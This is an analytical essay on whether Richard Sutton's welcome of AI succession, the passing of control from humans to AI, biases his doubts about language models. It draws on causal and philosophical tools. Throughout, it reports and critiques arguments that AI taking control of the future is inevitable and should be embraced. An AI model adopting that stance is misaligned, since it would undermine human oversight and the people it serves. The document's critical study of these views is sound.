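# Attitudes toward AI succession and forecasts about language models: does one bias the other?

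## Richard Sutton's two claims about the future of AI

AI succession is the passing of control over the future from humans to AI systems, or to humans augmented by AI. Much writing about AI treats this as a disaster to prevent. Some researchers and technology executives think people should welcome it, or at least not resist it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on how humans might keep or lose control of AI, describes such ideas as gradually gaining support.

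Researchers also disagree about whether language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will ever reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of tasks that humans can. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. Today they usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts them to gain more reward.

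Some researchers accept AI succession but doubt language models. An outsider who relies on their technical forecasts may wonder whether this attitude has biased them, since how someone feels about succession should reveal little about whether language models will become capable enough to succeed humans. The clearest example is Richard Sutton, a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He argues for both views in public, often within the same hour.

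### The four steps

Sutton set out his reasoning about succession in September 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview of a little over an hour. It has four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single point of view, and people have no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
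4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Put together, Sutton said, these make it more or less inevitable that control will pass to AI or to people whom AI has augmented.

The lack of a world government matters because nobody could halt the research, however many people wanted to. The steps about research explain how a successor would arise, but only the last step moves power from humans to that successor, and Sutton offered Patel no mechanism for it. More intelligent people have often lost to opponents with greater numbers, more money or better weapons, so the last step needs more defense than Sutton gave it, although the phrase "over time" allows the transfer to take a long time.

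Sutton seems to have grown more confident that all four steps will happen. In *Creating Human-level AI*, an undated set of lecture slides, he put the chance that human-level AI ever arrives at about 90%, and allowed that humanity might destroy itself first. (The slides predict that a computer will become world champion at Go in 2025, so they date from before the program AlphaGo beat a grandmaster in 2016.) By the time of the Patel interview, he considered all four steps "clear and sure to happen".

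The argument doesn't depend on what kind of machine the successor is. A researcher who expected language models to become superintelligent could accept every step. Patel, who spent much of the interview defending language models as a foundation for further learning, accepted them all.

### Why Sutton welcomes succession

Predicting succession is different from accepting it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and sees no outcome for humanity after superintelligence other than permanent disempowerment, though he said he would prefer a different one. Someone could also predict succession and be indifferent to it. Sutton both predicts and accepts succession, and his reasons for accepting it go beyond the four steps.

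Sutton's claims start from the history of the universe, which he divides into four stages. Dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed entities. He calls humans, animals and plants "replicators" because they make copies of themselves without knowing how the copies work, as parents produce intelligent children without understanding intelligence. He argues that the makers of a designed mind do understand it, so they can change it in ways and at speeds that reproduction does not allow, and that such minds can design others. Sutton thinks humans should be proud of starting this transition, which he also considers a success in their attempt, over thousands of years, to understand themselves. It seems to him that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers, though he finds it curious that something they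 feel so strongly about could be a choice.

Kinship did not reassure Patel, who pointed out that Nazis were humans too and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing over power. Sutton replied that most people have little influence on events as it is, and that openness to change depends on how good one thinks the present is. He thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel then gave the example of Russia in the 1900s, where a person tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he did not really answer Patel's point. He turned to what he calls entitlement, the feeling that humans were here first and so should always have things go well for them. He found it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future develop as one wishes, since other people want something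 else and conflict follows. He would rather people worked toward their own local goals. Entitlement is an old theme of his, and his slides end with a short program for sharing power with AIs that begins with losing one's sense of entitlement and continues with including AIs in one's circle of empathy.

He did qualify his view, telling Patel that succession could turn out well or badly and that change should be voluntary, not imposed by others. That wish is hard to reconcile with the four steps. If nobody can stop succession, people who would rather not take part cannot refuse succession itself, so "voluntary" can only describe how they are treated during the transition.

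### What he has said since 2015

Sutton's attitude toward AI succession predates today's language models. In a 2015 talk quoted in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, he imagined that everything fails and AI kills everyone, then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the last form of intelligent life. This comes close to indifference about human survival, but he evidently cares about the future of understanding and consciousness, which he told the magazine "can go on without meat humans".

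In 2023 he addressed at least two conferences on the subject. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes one in Toronto, where Sutton suggested that people might treat some AIs as citizens instead of tools (he excepted systems such as self-driving cars) and urged people to celebrate what AIs achieve. He also gave a talk entitled *AI succession* at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes him telling the audience there not to fear or resist succession but to "embrace it and prepare for it". In August 2024 he appeared on The Trajectory's podcast series about worthy successors to humanity, in an episode titled *Richard Sutton* (2024) and subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place".

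Sutton's optimism about succession has varied more than his acceptance of it. In his 2015 remarks he openly considered extinction, and in July 2023, according to Jacobin, he said that AI "could displace us from existence". In June 2025, at the National University of Singapore, he expected the result to be an "unalloyed good", as NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reported. Three months later he conceded to Patel that bad outcomes were possible. In 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an investor asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if his work succeeded, and he answered that he did not think that was true at all. His old slides describe conventional humans as inevitably becoming less important. One can reconcile most of these statements, since less important is not the same as irrelevant, and the difference in audience may explain some of the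 rest. But no single quotation is enough to establish how well he expects succession to go.

Critics have read Sutton harshly. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* classes him among "AI collaborationists", a term that likens him to someone who sides with the enemy in a war. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which quotes his description of superhuman AI as "beyond good and bad", objects more carefully that many thinkers of this kind confuse evolution with progress and assume that people should welcome whatever evolution tends toward.

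The objection partly applies to Sutton. The abstract of his February 2026 lecture, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), moves directly from the claim that AI is the universe's inevitable next step to the conclusion that people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Inevitability alone does not support that conclusion, since many inevitable things are bad. In the Patel interview, though, he gave two reasons that do not rest on inevitability, namely the worth of understanding the mind and the poor state of the world. These are value judgments that a reader can reject, but they do not depend on a mistake about evolution.

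### Language models and the date of general intelligence

Sutton is just as blunt in his doubts about language models. In the 2025 interview he said that such systems start "in the wrong place", though the phrase "dead end" in the headline is Patel's. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), an account of a lecture at MIT, attributed "dead end" to him as a judgment about superintelligence. He objects that a language model learns what people say and do, when it should learn from the results of its own actions, and that it stops learning when training ends. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed while people use it. Sutton wants continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while it is in use, as any animal does. When Patel proposed adding reinforcement learning on top of a language model, Sutton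 replied that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice. Still, he told Sequoia Capital that language models are an amazing scientific breakthrough, and guessed that skill with language makes up 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence.

Sutton still thinks AI will probably reach human level. His slides give a 25% chance that it will do so by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance that it never will. In *The Future of AI*, an abstract for a talk at the University of British Columbia, Sutton (2016) wrote that superintelligence was not imminent but might well come within our lifetimes. In Synced's *Interview with Dr.Richard Sutton* (2017), he thought researchers might have the algorithms for strong AI by 2030, or might need ten more years. In Singapore in 2025, he spoke of several decades, though he was referring to superintelligent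 agents. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AGI might need another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to a Chinese news report by 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

On the same day, he told reporters of a median estimate of 2040, which could be ten years too late or twenty years too early. The Chinese record of the interview by 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, presents this as the industry's estimate rather than his personal forecast. But he had given even odds by the same year in the slides about a decade earlier, so the attribution may have shifted in translation, or he may now find that the industry agrees with him. Either way, he reported the figure without objecting to it. If 2040 is still roughly his own estimate, the rise of language models from obscurity to the center of the field has hardly changed it.

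So Sutton doubts one route to general intelligence, but he still expects it within a couple of decades, from machines that learn by acting. That same July, he left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start a laboratory that will try to build such machines (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

### Both claims in one lecture

The February 2026 abstract for a talk Sutton gave at a meeting at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, combines a forecast about technology, a political program and a welcome to AI succession. According to the abstract, AI that learns from experience will be much more powerful than today's AI, which learns from human data. People should seek decentralized cooperation, it argues, and avoid centralized control of AI based on fear or safety. It also describes AI as the universe's next big step.

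He had likewise made both claims in Singapore, where he predicted that the world would come to see language models as a "momentary fixation" and declared AI the inevitable next step in the development of the universe. In Shanghai in September 2025, he covered the four steps and the limits of learning from human data in a single keynote, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The title of his talk at a conference in Edmonton that year, Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), also joins the two themes. The "era of experience" is his name for the period after AI stops depending on human data, and the "age of design" is the last of his cosmic stages.

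Sutton often makes the two claims together, but not always. The Tech's report on the MIT lecture, which dealt with how to build a learning agent, contains nothing about succession, and Rifat's account of the Toronto session contains no attack on language models. Both themes appear to be long-standing. The slides from before 2016 already contain the age of design and the advice about entitlement, next to a plan for AI that learns from the experience of robots. In the Synced interview, Sutton was already praising reinforcement learning because it lets a system learn during normal operation. His doubt about language models applies that preference to a newer kind of system.

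Sutton may have formed his view of how minds learn separately from his view of who should inherit the future, and simply like to talk about both. The two views may also depend on each other. The successor he is proud of is a mind that finds things out for itself, so a system that learns by imitating people may seem to him the wrong sort of heir, whatever it can do. Sutton himself has linked other people's forecasts to their interests, saying in the Shanghai keynote that fear of AI is exaggerated and that some who stoke it benefit from it. If interests can bias a fearful forecast, hopes can presumably bias a forecast about language models.

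## What it means for an attitude and a forecast to be independent

Sutton's hopes for AI succession could have biased his forecast about language models only if they influenced it. People often argue about this causal claim using other kinds of evidence, such as whether the two views contradict each other or how often the same people hold both. But an attitude and a forecast can be causally, logically or statistically independent, and evidence of one kind of independence may be poor evidence of the others.

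An attitude and a forecast are *logically* independent if a person can hold either one and reject the other without contradiction. They are *statistically* independent within a group of people if knowing that someone in the group holds one doesn't help predict whether that person holds the other. They are *causally* independent if neither helps cause the other.

Someone who alleges bias claims that an attitude influenced a forecast, and assumes that the attitude is not evidence for it. If the goodness of succession were a sound reason to expect language models to fail, someone who based that forecast on it would be reasoning well. Sutton himself alleged bias when he told Sequoia Capital that researchers with an affection for existing human knowledge "ended up wanting that to win", and so played down learning. He guessed that his listeners thought he had the opposite bias, that he loved learning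 and wanted to dismiss prior knowledge. He rejected that view, but gave them no way to tell his case from his rivals'.

Statistical independence is the easiest of the three to check, because it only takes counting. If 30% of a group accept succession and 50% doubt language models, independence means 15% do both, since 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A clearly higher or lower share means the views are connected somehow.

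*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found connections of this sort between wishes and factual beliefs. Field asked 111 AI experts when people should build AGI, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The experts also rated their agreement with a set of statements from 1 to 5. Those who wanted AGI soon leaned toward agreeing that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly (averaging 3.4), while those who wanted nobody ever to build it disagreed (1.8). The belief that some AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose own welfare matters, was largely unrelated to the other answers. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and the survey did not ask about succession, so the figures are more useful as an example than as an estimate of what the field believes.

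The cause of the correlation is unclear. Someone who trusts the off switch has a fair reason to want AGI sooner, but someone who wants AGI sooner may also come to trust the off switch too easily, and a person's line of work could influence both answers. Field gave each participant one of four articles at random, which might have shown whether a change in belief brings a change in attitude, but their answers hardly changed.

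### Facts, values and the four steps

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Philosophers still argue about what he meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no conclusion about value follows validly from purely factual premises. Others take him to mean that people's first ideas of right and wrong have to come from feelings of approval and disapproval, not from reasoning alone. Someone who already has those ideas might then draw moral conclusions from facts about what people approve of. The difference matters little for judging arguments about succession, because on both readings approval of succession has to come from something other than the bare facts.

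All four steps of Sutton's argument, from the lack of a world government to the power of the most intelligent, are factual claims, and so is their conclusion that succession will happen. Whether they are true does not depend on what anyone would like. Sutton separately makes value judgments. He says that humans should be proud of the transition and give up their sense of entitlement, and, as Rifat reported from Toronto, that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

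The step from "inevitable" to "should be embraced" in the abstract of Sutton's IPAM lecture needs another premise to connect the two kinds of claim. One candidate is that resisting the inevitable is pointless. This gives some support to the weaker form of acceptance, not resisting, though people who cannot prevent an event can often delay it or affect how it goes. But futility is a reason for resignation, and Sutton asks for courage, pride and a sense of adventure. To justify those, he needs a premise about what makes minds or futures valuable, and a reader can reject that premise while accepting all four of his steps.

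Hume thought that facts alone could not settle such a disagreement. In his example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. On his view, a person who is content for AI to replace humanity makes no error of reasoning just by having that preference, and neither does a person who would fight it.

None of the four steps mentions language models. The second comes closest, since it concerns how researchers will arrive at intelligence, and Sutton has forecast when that will happen. In July 2026 he told an audience in Shanghai that his standard prediction for when people will understand intelligence at a deep level is a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040 (金, *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*, 2026). He presented these numbers as his own, which makes it more likely that the 2040 median he gave reporters that month was also his own and not just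 the industry's. The forecast does not specify what kind of system will come out of that understanding.

Read strictly, though, the second step doesn't cover a language model that becomes superintelligent before anybody has worked out how intelligence works. This could happen because a language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that its makers cannot easily interpret. The third and fourth steps would still apply to it, so succession would still follow, but Sutton might not take pride in it. He celebrates a designed successor partly because its designers understand it, and a system that nobody understood would resemble the "replicators" it was supposed to improve on. So the forecast of succession doesn't depend on how superintelligence is reached, though one of his reasons for welcoming succession may.

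Sutton's technical argument also doesn't depend on his view of succession. In his MIT lecture, as The Tech reported it, he started from the fact that the world is complex and contains other minds as complex as the agent's own. No designer can supply in advance all the concepts an agent will need, so the agent has to form new ones while it is in use. He added that builders should be "proud" of what an agent can do by itself at runtime, which is a value judgment, but the argument doesn't rely on it. Unless the definition of intelligence already contains a value judgment, then, forecasting succession, welcoming it and doubting language models are logically independent, and Patel was consistent when he accepted all four steps, stayed worried about succession and defended language models.

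### How one theory could produce both views

Logically independent views can still tend to occur in the same people. In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events occur together more often than chance would predict, either one causes the other or an earlier common cause produces both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with a barometer, whose mercury often drops before a storm. The barometer doesn't affect the weather. A fall in air pressure causes both the drop in the mercury and the storm, so when the pressure falls, a storm is just as likely if the barometer is broken. In Reichenbach's term, the air pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm, because anyone who knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the mercury.

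In Sutton's case, the obvious candidate for a common cause is his theory of intelligence. He told Patel that he likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He thinks minds, human and animal alike, reach their goals by acting and learning from the consequences. "We're an animal first", he said, and he called language a small veneer on the surface. In his opinion, understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He told Sequoia Capital that it is "hubristic" to emphasize how humans differ from animals.

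This theory leads to doubt about language models. When Patel suggested that such a model has a goal, which is to predict the next piece of text, Sutton answered that this is not a real goal because predicting text does not change the world. And if language is a veneer, a system that is brilliant at language may still lack most of what lies underneath.

The same theory could also make a person more comfortable with non-human minds. If a squirrel, a human and a machine can all be intelligent in the same sense, the human mind has less claim to special treatment, and a non-human successor seems less alien. This second connection is looser. The theory doesn't rank minds, so someone can accept it and still want humans to keep the planet.

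Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 AI researchers hold the theory. Of these 40, 75% doubt language models and 50% accept succession. Of the 60 who reject the theory, 25% doubt language models and 20% accept succession. Suppose also that within each group, those who accept succession are just as likely to doubt language models as those who don't.

| | Doubters among those who accept succession | Doubters among those who do not |
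|---|---|---|
| Hold the theory (40) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Reject the theory (60) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| All researchers (100) | 18 of 32 (56%) | 27 of 68 (40%) |

In the bottom row, accepters doubt language models noticeably more often than other people do, entirely because a larger share of them hold the theory (20 of the 32 accepters, compared with 20 of the 68 others). A pollster who never asked about the theory would see only that row and might wrongly conclude that liking succession makes people skeptical of language models. If all 32 accepters stopped accepting succession and nothing else changed, there would still be 45 doubters.

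A researcher's acceptance of AI succession can therefore help an outsider predict what the researcher thinks of language models without giving any reason to discount that opinion. Doubt about language models would be as sound as the theory behind it. If the theory is wrong, many of the doubters are wrong too, but their mistake is about how minds work and does not come from their feelings about humanity's future.

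#### What the common cause leaves open

Even a well-established common cause may not explain a particular person's views. Reichenbach imagined a traveling theater company whose leading man and leading lady fall ill on the same night more often than chance would predict, because they eat together and sometimes share bad food. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's probabilities for this example, bad food is the cause on about 88% of the nights when both are ill, and the rest are coincidences. Among the invented researchers, 15 of the 18 who hold both views (83%) also hold the theory, and the other three came to both views in some other way. Sutton certainly holds the theory, but something else may have made him comfortable with succession.

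The order of events helps somewhat, since a cause has to come before its effects. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that when he moved to Alberta in 2003 he was only "doubling down" on what he had always thought, that learning and having a goal are central to the mind. His known remarks about succession begin in the 2010s. Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) shows him in April 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, urging Alberta to try to understand intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence. His criticism of today's language models had to come later because the models themselves did. This order fits a common cause, and it practically rules out the idea that disappointment with language models led him to accept succession. But he accepted succession before he doubted these models, so acceptance could have added to a skepticism that began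 with his view of the mind.

A survey of real researchers would face two further problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that a factor can pass all of Reichenbach's statistical tests without being a common cause. For instance, working at a reinforcement-learning laboratory might pass them just because the people who work there tend to hold the theory. A real common cause can also fail the tests if there is a second common cause. Suppose the theory and a particular teacher's influence both push people toward the two views. Then the views will still be correlated among people who all hold the theory, although neither view influences the other.

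Sutton's theory of intelligence and his doubt about language models may also overlap too much for one to count as the cause of the other. If intelligence requires goals, and language models have none, then the doubt is already part of the theory, and it would be odd to say the theory causes it. In that case, the theory and the doubt form one part of his outlook and his acceptance of succession forms another, and only the acceptance still needs a psychological explanation.

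General optimism about science is another possible common cause. *Conditional Values* (2026), an analysis of survey answers from many countries, reports that a broad belief in the benefits of science and technology was the best single predictor of favorable views of AI, though its strength varied from place to place. Such optimism might well make people readier to welcome succession, but it would presumably also make them expect more from language models, so it is a poor explanation of why anyone would combine acceptance with doubt. It matters more because it could hide the effect of another common cause. If a theory of intelligence leads people to combine acceptance with doubt, while optimism leads them to combine acceptance with high expectations, the effects might cancel out. A survey could then find no correlation between attitude and forecast even though they shared powerful causes,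 so statistical independence does not prove causal independence.

### When a fact may change an attitude

Facts can reasonably affect attitudes despite Hume's gap. Hume observed that people often feel something because they believe something, and that the feeling readily goes away when they discover the belief is mistaken. For example, a person who looks forward to a visit stops doing so on hearing that the visitor has canceled. Logic does not require this change, but it is how a sensible person responds to news.

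Acceptance of succession usually rests on beliefs about the successors in the same way. Sutton's objection to treating AIs as slaves assumes that AIs can be wronged. If AI minds have no goals and no experience, the objection would lose much of its force, and the handover would look less like children taking over from their parents. Experts disagree widely about whether AI minds will be like that. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that AI researchers' median estimate of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience exists was 1% for 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Their median estimate of the chance that no AI system will ever have it was 10%, though the average was 29%. Anyone who welcomes succession because they expect the successors to have lives of their own ought to welcome it less if there is good evidence that they will not.

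Doubt about language models can therefore affect a person's attitude toward AI succession without biasing it. A researcher who thinks that these models have no goals could reasonably look forward to a future run by learning agents but dread one run by language models.

It is harder to defend letting an attitude influence a forecast. A researcher may hate the idea of a text predictor inheriting the Earth, but that hatred is not evidence about what text predictors can learn. Nor is the comfort that someone who dreads succession takes in thinking language models have stalled, or the hope of someone who has spent a career on language models and wants nothing to stop their progress. Each of them could have the same wish whether the forecast was true or false, so the wish can't help show which it is.

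Wishes sometimes change the future, because people act on them. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and the co-founder of his new laboratory, told Sequoia Capital that other research groups do not seem to believe in the far more energy-efficient designs that he and Sutton have in mind, and that people who don't believe in them won't work on the problems. A forecaster can reasonably consider such enthusiasm when estimating what the field will produce. But the evidence is then the effort that enthusiasts will put in, and a forecaster who hopes they fail should give it the same weight.

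The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risk of AI takeover, has recommended a habit that makes it harder for a wish to influence a forecast. In a talk at the University of Texas at Austin in September 2025, he divided the worry about takeover into two premises: that superintelligent AI agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity, and that they might be motivated to do so. Many people, he said, reject the first premise and stop listening. He asked his audience to separate their attitude to the first premise from their attitude to the second, *conditional on the first*. A person can think it silly to expect such powerful AI and still admit that the situation would be frightening if it did arrive. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) had divided the case for concern more finely, into six premises.

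Both premises in the talk are factual, so anyone who applies the habit to succession has to add a question about value. The questions are then whether language models will lead to general intelligence, whether superintelligent AI would take control if it arrived by any route, and whether that would be good. Asking the later questions conditionally removes one motive for answering the first one wrongly. People who fear succession cannot avoid the second question by deciding that the technology will fail, because that question is about what would happen if it succeeded. Those who long for succession also have to consider what it would be like with the successors we would actually get.

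Asking how someone would feel about superintelligence "if it arrives" leaves out how it was built, which may affect the outcome. A superintelligence that grew out of human writing might treat people differently from one that learned everything by trial and error. The most revealing question for Sutton would be about language models, the route he rejects. When they discussed succession, Patel did not ask whether Sutton would be equally proud of successors that had grown out of language models. If he would be, his acceptance of succession gives him little reason to hope that language models fail. Otherwise, he has a stake in whether they succeed, though that doesn't mean he lets it affect his judgment.

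## How values enter through definitions and standards of proof

A forecast can depend on its author's values even if the author doesn't let wishes about the outcome influence it. An expert who says that language models will never be intelligent has to decide what "intelligent" means and how much evidence is enough to say "never", and values can affect both decisions.

### Words that describe and judge at once

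When we call a firefighter courageous, we report that she went into danger and praise her for it. Philosophers call such words *thick concepts*, a term Bernard Williams coined, and contrast them with thin concepts like "good" and "right", which express a judgment but little description. Hilary Putnam used thick concepts to argue that nobody can fully separate facts from values. Others doubt that thick concepts support such a sweeping conclusion.

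Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, stays out of that dispute and asks what scientists should do when a thick concept turns up in a hypothesis. She calls the result a *mixed claim*. A hypothesis is mixed if it asserts a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (A prudential judgment is about what is good for a person.)

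One of Alexandrova's examples is the claim that people with long commutes have lower well-being. Before psychologists can test it, they have to decide what well-being is. Some measure the balance of good feelings over bad, others ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and others look for signs of good functioning. The choice can change the answer. Alexandrova points to a paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that a high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether money makes people better off then depends on the definition, even when everyone reads the data correctly.

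Her definition of a mixed claim leaves out cognitive values such as simplicity and explanatory power, so a psychologist who prefers one definition of memory because it leads to better experiments has not made a mixed claim.

### What Sutton found and what he chose

"Intelligence" is usually a compliment, and scholars have never agreed on what it describes. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 70-odd definitions, so anyone who uses the word in a forecast has made a choice. Sutton chose McCarthy's definition, which is about achieving goals. That emphasis is common. According to *playing taboo with intelligence*, an essay on how to argue about AI, the definitions Legg collected often mention an agent's ability to succeed at some goal and to adapt to different environments. Sutton doesn't require a system to set its own goals. He told Patel that the reward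 can be anything, such as winning for a chess program or nuts for a squirrel. But he does require some goal, because without one "you're just a behaving system" and not "anything special". McCarthy's definition can separate systems that achieve goals from systems that don't, but calling the first group special is a value judgment.

Sutton replied to Patel that predicting text is "not a substantive goal." This claim rests partly on the fact that the model's guesses don't change the text in the first stage of training. But Sutton also chose to define a goal as something that has to involve changing the world. In ordinary English, an astronomer who wants only to predict eclipses has a goal, even though she can't influence them.

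Patel then brought up models that had performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton agreed that such systems "can have a goal to find the proof". He said that mathematics is different because it is mostly computing consequences, while a system has to learn about the physical world by seeing what happens. So he accepts that some systems built on language models can have goals, but he still objects to where their knowledge comes from.

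"Understanding" raises a similar problem. Sutton told Patel that reinforcement learning is about understanding the world, while language models are about mimicking people, who are the ones with a model of the world. His test was that a system that really predicts what will happen is surprised when something else happens, and changes as a result. Patel objected that a model working on a math problem often notices that its approach is wrong and starts again. Sutton did not accept this, and seems to count only changes that last after the conversation ends. He may have a good reason, since an employee who forgot each day's lessons overnight would be of limited use. But then he could forecast which jobs language models will fail at because of this limit, and people could check that forecast without agreeing on what understanding is.

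Values are easiest to see in Sutton's remark that language is a small veneer on animal intelligence. Research has found that humans share basic learning processes with other animals. How much understanding squirrels would help researchers understand humans is also a factual question, though nobody can answer it yet. But when Patel brought up research on what distinguishes humans, Sutton replied that what we have in common with other animals is "more interesting". This is a judgment about what to study, which Alexandrova treats as a legitimate way for values to set a research agenda, separate from the question of what is true. Whether the veneer is "small" depends on the measure. Language takes up little of evolutionary history, but it may account for most of the difference in power between humans and squirrels, and power is what matters for succession.

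How to define "discovery" is also a choice. If it means producing something true and worth knowing that nobody knew before, a system that proves a new theorem has made a discovery. Someone who follows Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the physical world could reply that the system only worked out the consequences of known assumptions, and that discovery requires acting and observing the result. Both views depend on values, since somebody has to decide what is worth knowing.

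Sutton's forecast may still not be a mixed claim by Alexandrova's strict definition. If he prefers his definitions because they lead to better science, the values behind them are cognitive. Sutton (2001) gave such a reason in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that it matters how an AI system "was made", because a system too reliant on manual tuning can't grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads. The forecast becomes mixed if "intelligent" also means worthy of pride, or fit to inherit the future. His interviews don't make clear which meaning he intends, and he may not always separate the two.

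The difference matters for the last of Sutton's four steps, which depends on the kind of intelligence that helps a system gain resources and power, whether or not anyone admires it. A language model that fails his definition might still gain power, for instance if people keep giving it tasks and authority. Someone who hears that language models are not intelligent and concludes that they can't take over has switched from one definition of intelligence to the other.

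### The charge of essentialism

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, commented at length on the interview. He found it reasonable to think that a system that learns continually from the world might work better than today's models. But he called it absurd to say that language models have no goals and are not intelligent, and he considered the reasoning behind such claims a form of essentialism. He meant that people say language models can never do X because they lack Y, and keep believing this even after they are shown a language model that does X and often Y too. Sutton's own wording fits the label, since he told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence".

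The best answer comes from Sutton's other writing, where he is not an essentialist. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that "mind" is "just a word" that people can use as they like, and that even a thermostat is slightly mindlike. He borrowed a test of purpose from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rising through water stays stuck under an upturned jar, while a frog tries one thing after another until it gets around the jar. Anyone can apply this test by watching, without knowing what is inside the frog.

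He later took the same approach to McCarthy's definition. According to *sutton2020john*, a set of notes on his 2020 paper about it, Sutton holds that a system has goals if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. Someone who lives in a house thinks of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, but a person repairing it thinks about its parts. *Rich Sutton*, another reader's notes on his definition of intelligence, connects this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that having a goal is a property of the relationship between an observer and an object.

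This clears Sutton of essentialism, but it also undermines what he told Patel. A mathematician who watches a model drop one failed approach and try another can usefully describe it as trying to find a proof, just as James could describe the frog as trying to get out. An engineer examining the network's weights may have no use for that description. If goals depend on what is useful to an observer, "that's not a goal" is too sweeping. Sutton would have to argue that describing language models as having goals is rarely useful, and many people who use them would disagree.

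Another answer to Mowshowitz's objection is that a missing Y can cause a failure at X. In his 2001 essays, Sutton proposed a "verification principle", which holds that an AI system can maintain knowledge only as far as it can check that knowledge itself. He was criticizing large hand-built databases of facts, which might contain the sentence "birds have wings" but could not test it. But a system that can measure its own success at sitting can correct its own idea of a chair. Sutton predicted that systems unable to check their own knowledge would stay brittle, and no bigger than people could monitor. He wrote this two decades before ChatGPT, so he did not invent the criterion to exclude language models.

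"They can't do X because they lack Y" is a respectable hypothesis if X is defined without reference to Y and the person proposing it will admit it when X happens. Sutton's remarks on generalization, meaning how well what a system learns in one situation serves it in others, only partly pass this test. Patel cited the progress of language models from simple addition to Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that finding the only solution to a problem is not generalization, which means choosing well when several solutions fit. That distinction is fair, so Patel turned to programming, where many designs meet the same specification and AI agents increasingly choose ones that developers like. Sutton answered that nothing in the algorithm produces good generalization and that people adjust the systems until they get it. This answer mostly accepts the success but credits it to engineers. Who gets the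 credit matters to a forecast only if engineers will at some point be unable to keep making adjustments.

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel made an older proposal for keeping values out of such disputes. As Alexandrova reconstructs it, scientists should put the definition into an "if" clause. Someone can then say "If intelligence means learning from the results of one's own actions while in use, then language models won't have it" without accepting that definition. Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which "if" clauses to study, and that scientists often choose well because of their factual knowledge. Sutton's decades of work on learning give his definition some authority. Alexandrova recommends that researchers state the values behind their definitions, check whether their result holds under rival ones, and consult the people affected if it doesn't. An outsider can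 easily check this too. If an expert expects language models to fail under every plausible definition of general intelligence, the choice of definition hardly matters.

### How much evidence is enough

Even with a definition that everyone accepts, an expert has to decide when the evidence justifies a flat statement. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision is partly ethical. He was dissatisfied with the familiar observation that scientists are human and full of "predilections", because his opponents could reply that a perfect scientist would keep these out of the work. His own argument applies to the perfect scientist too:

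1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

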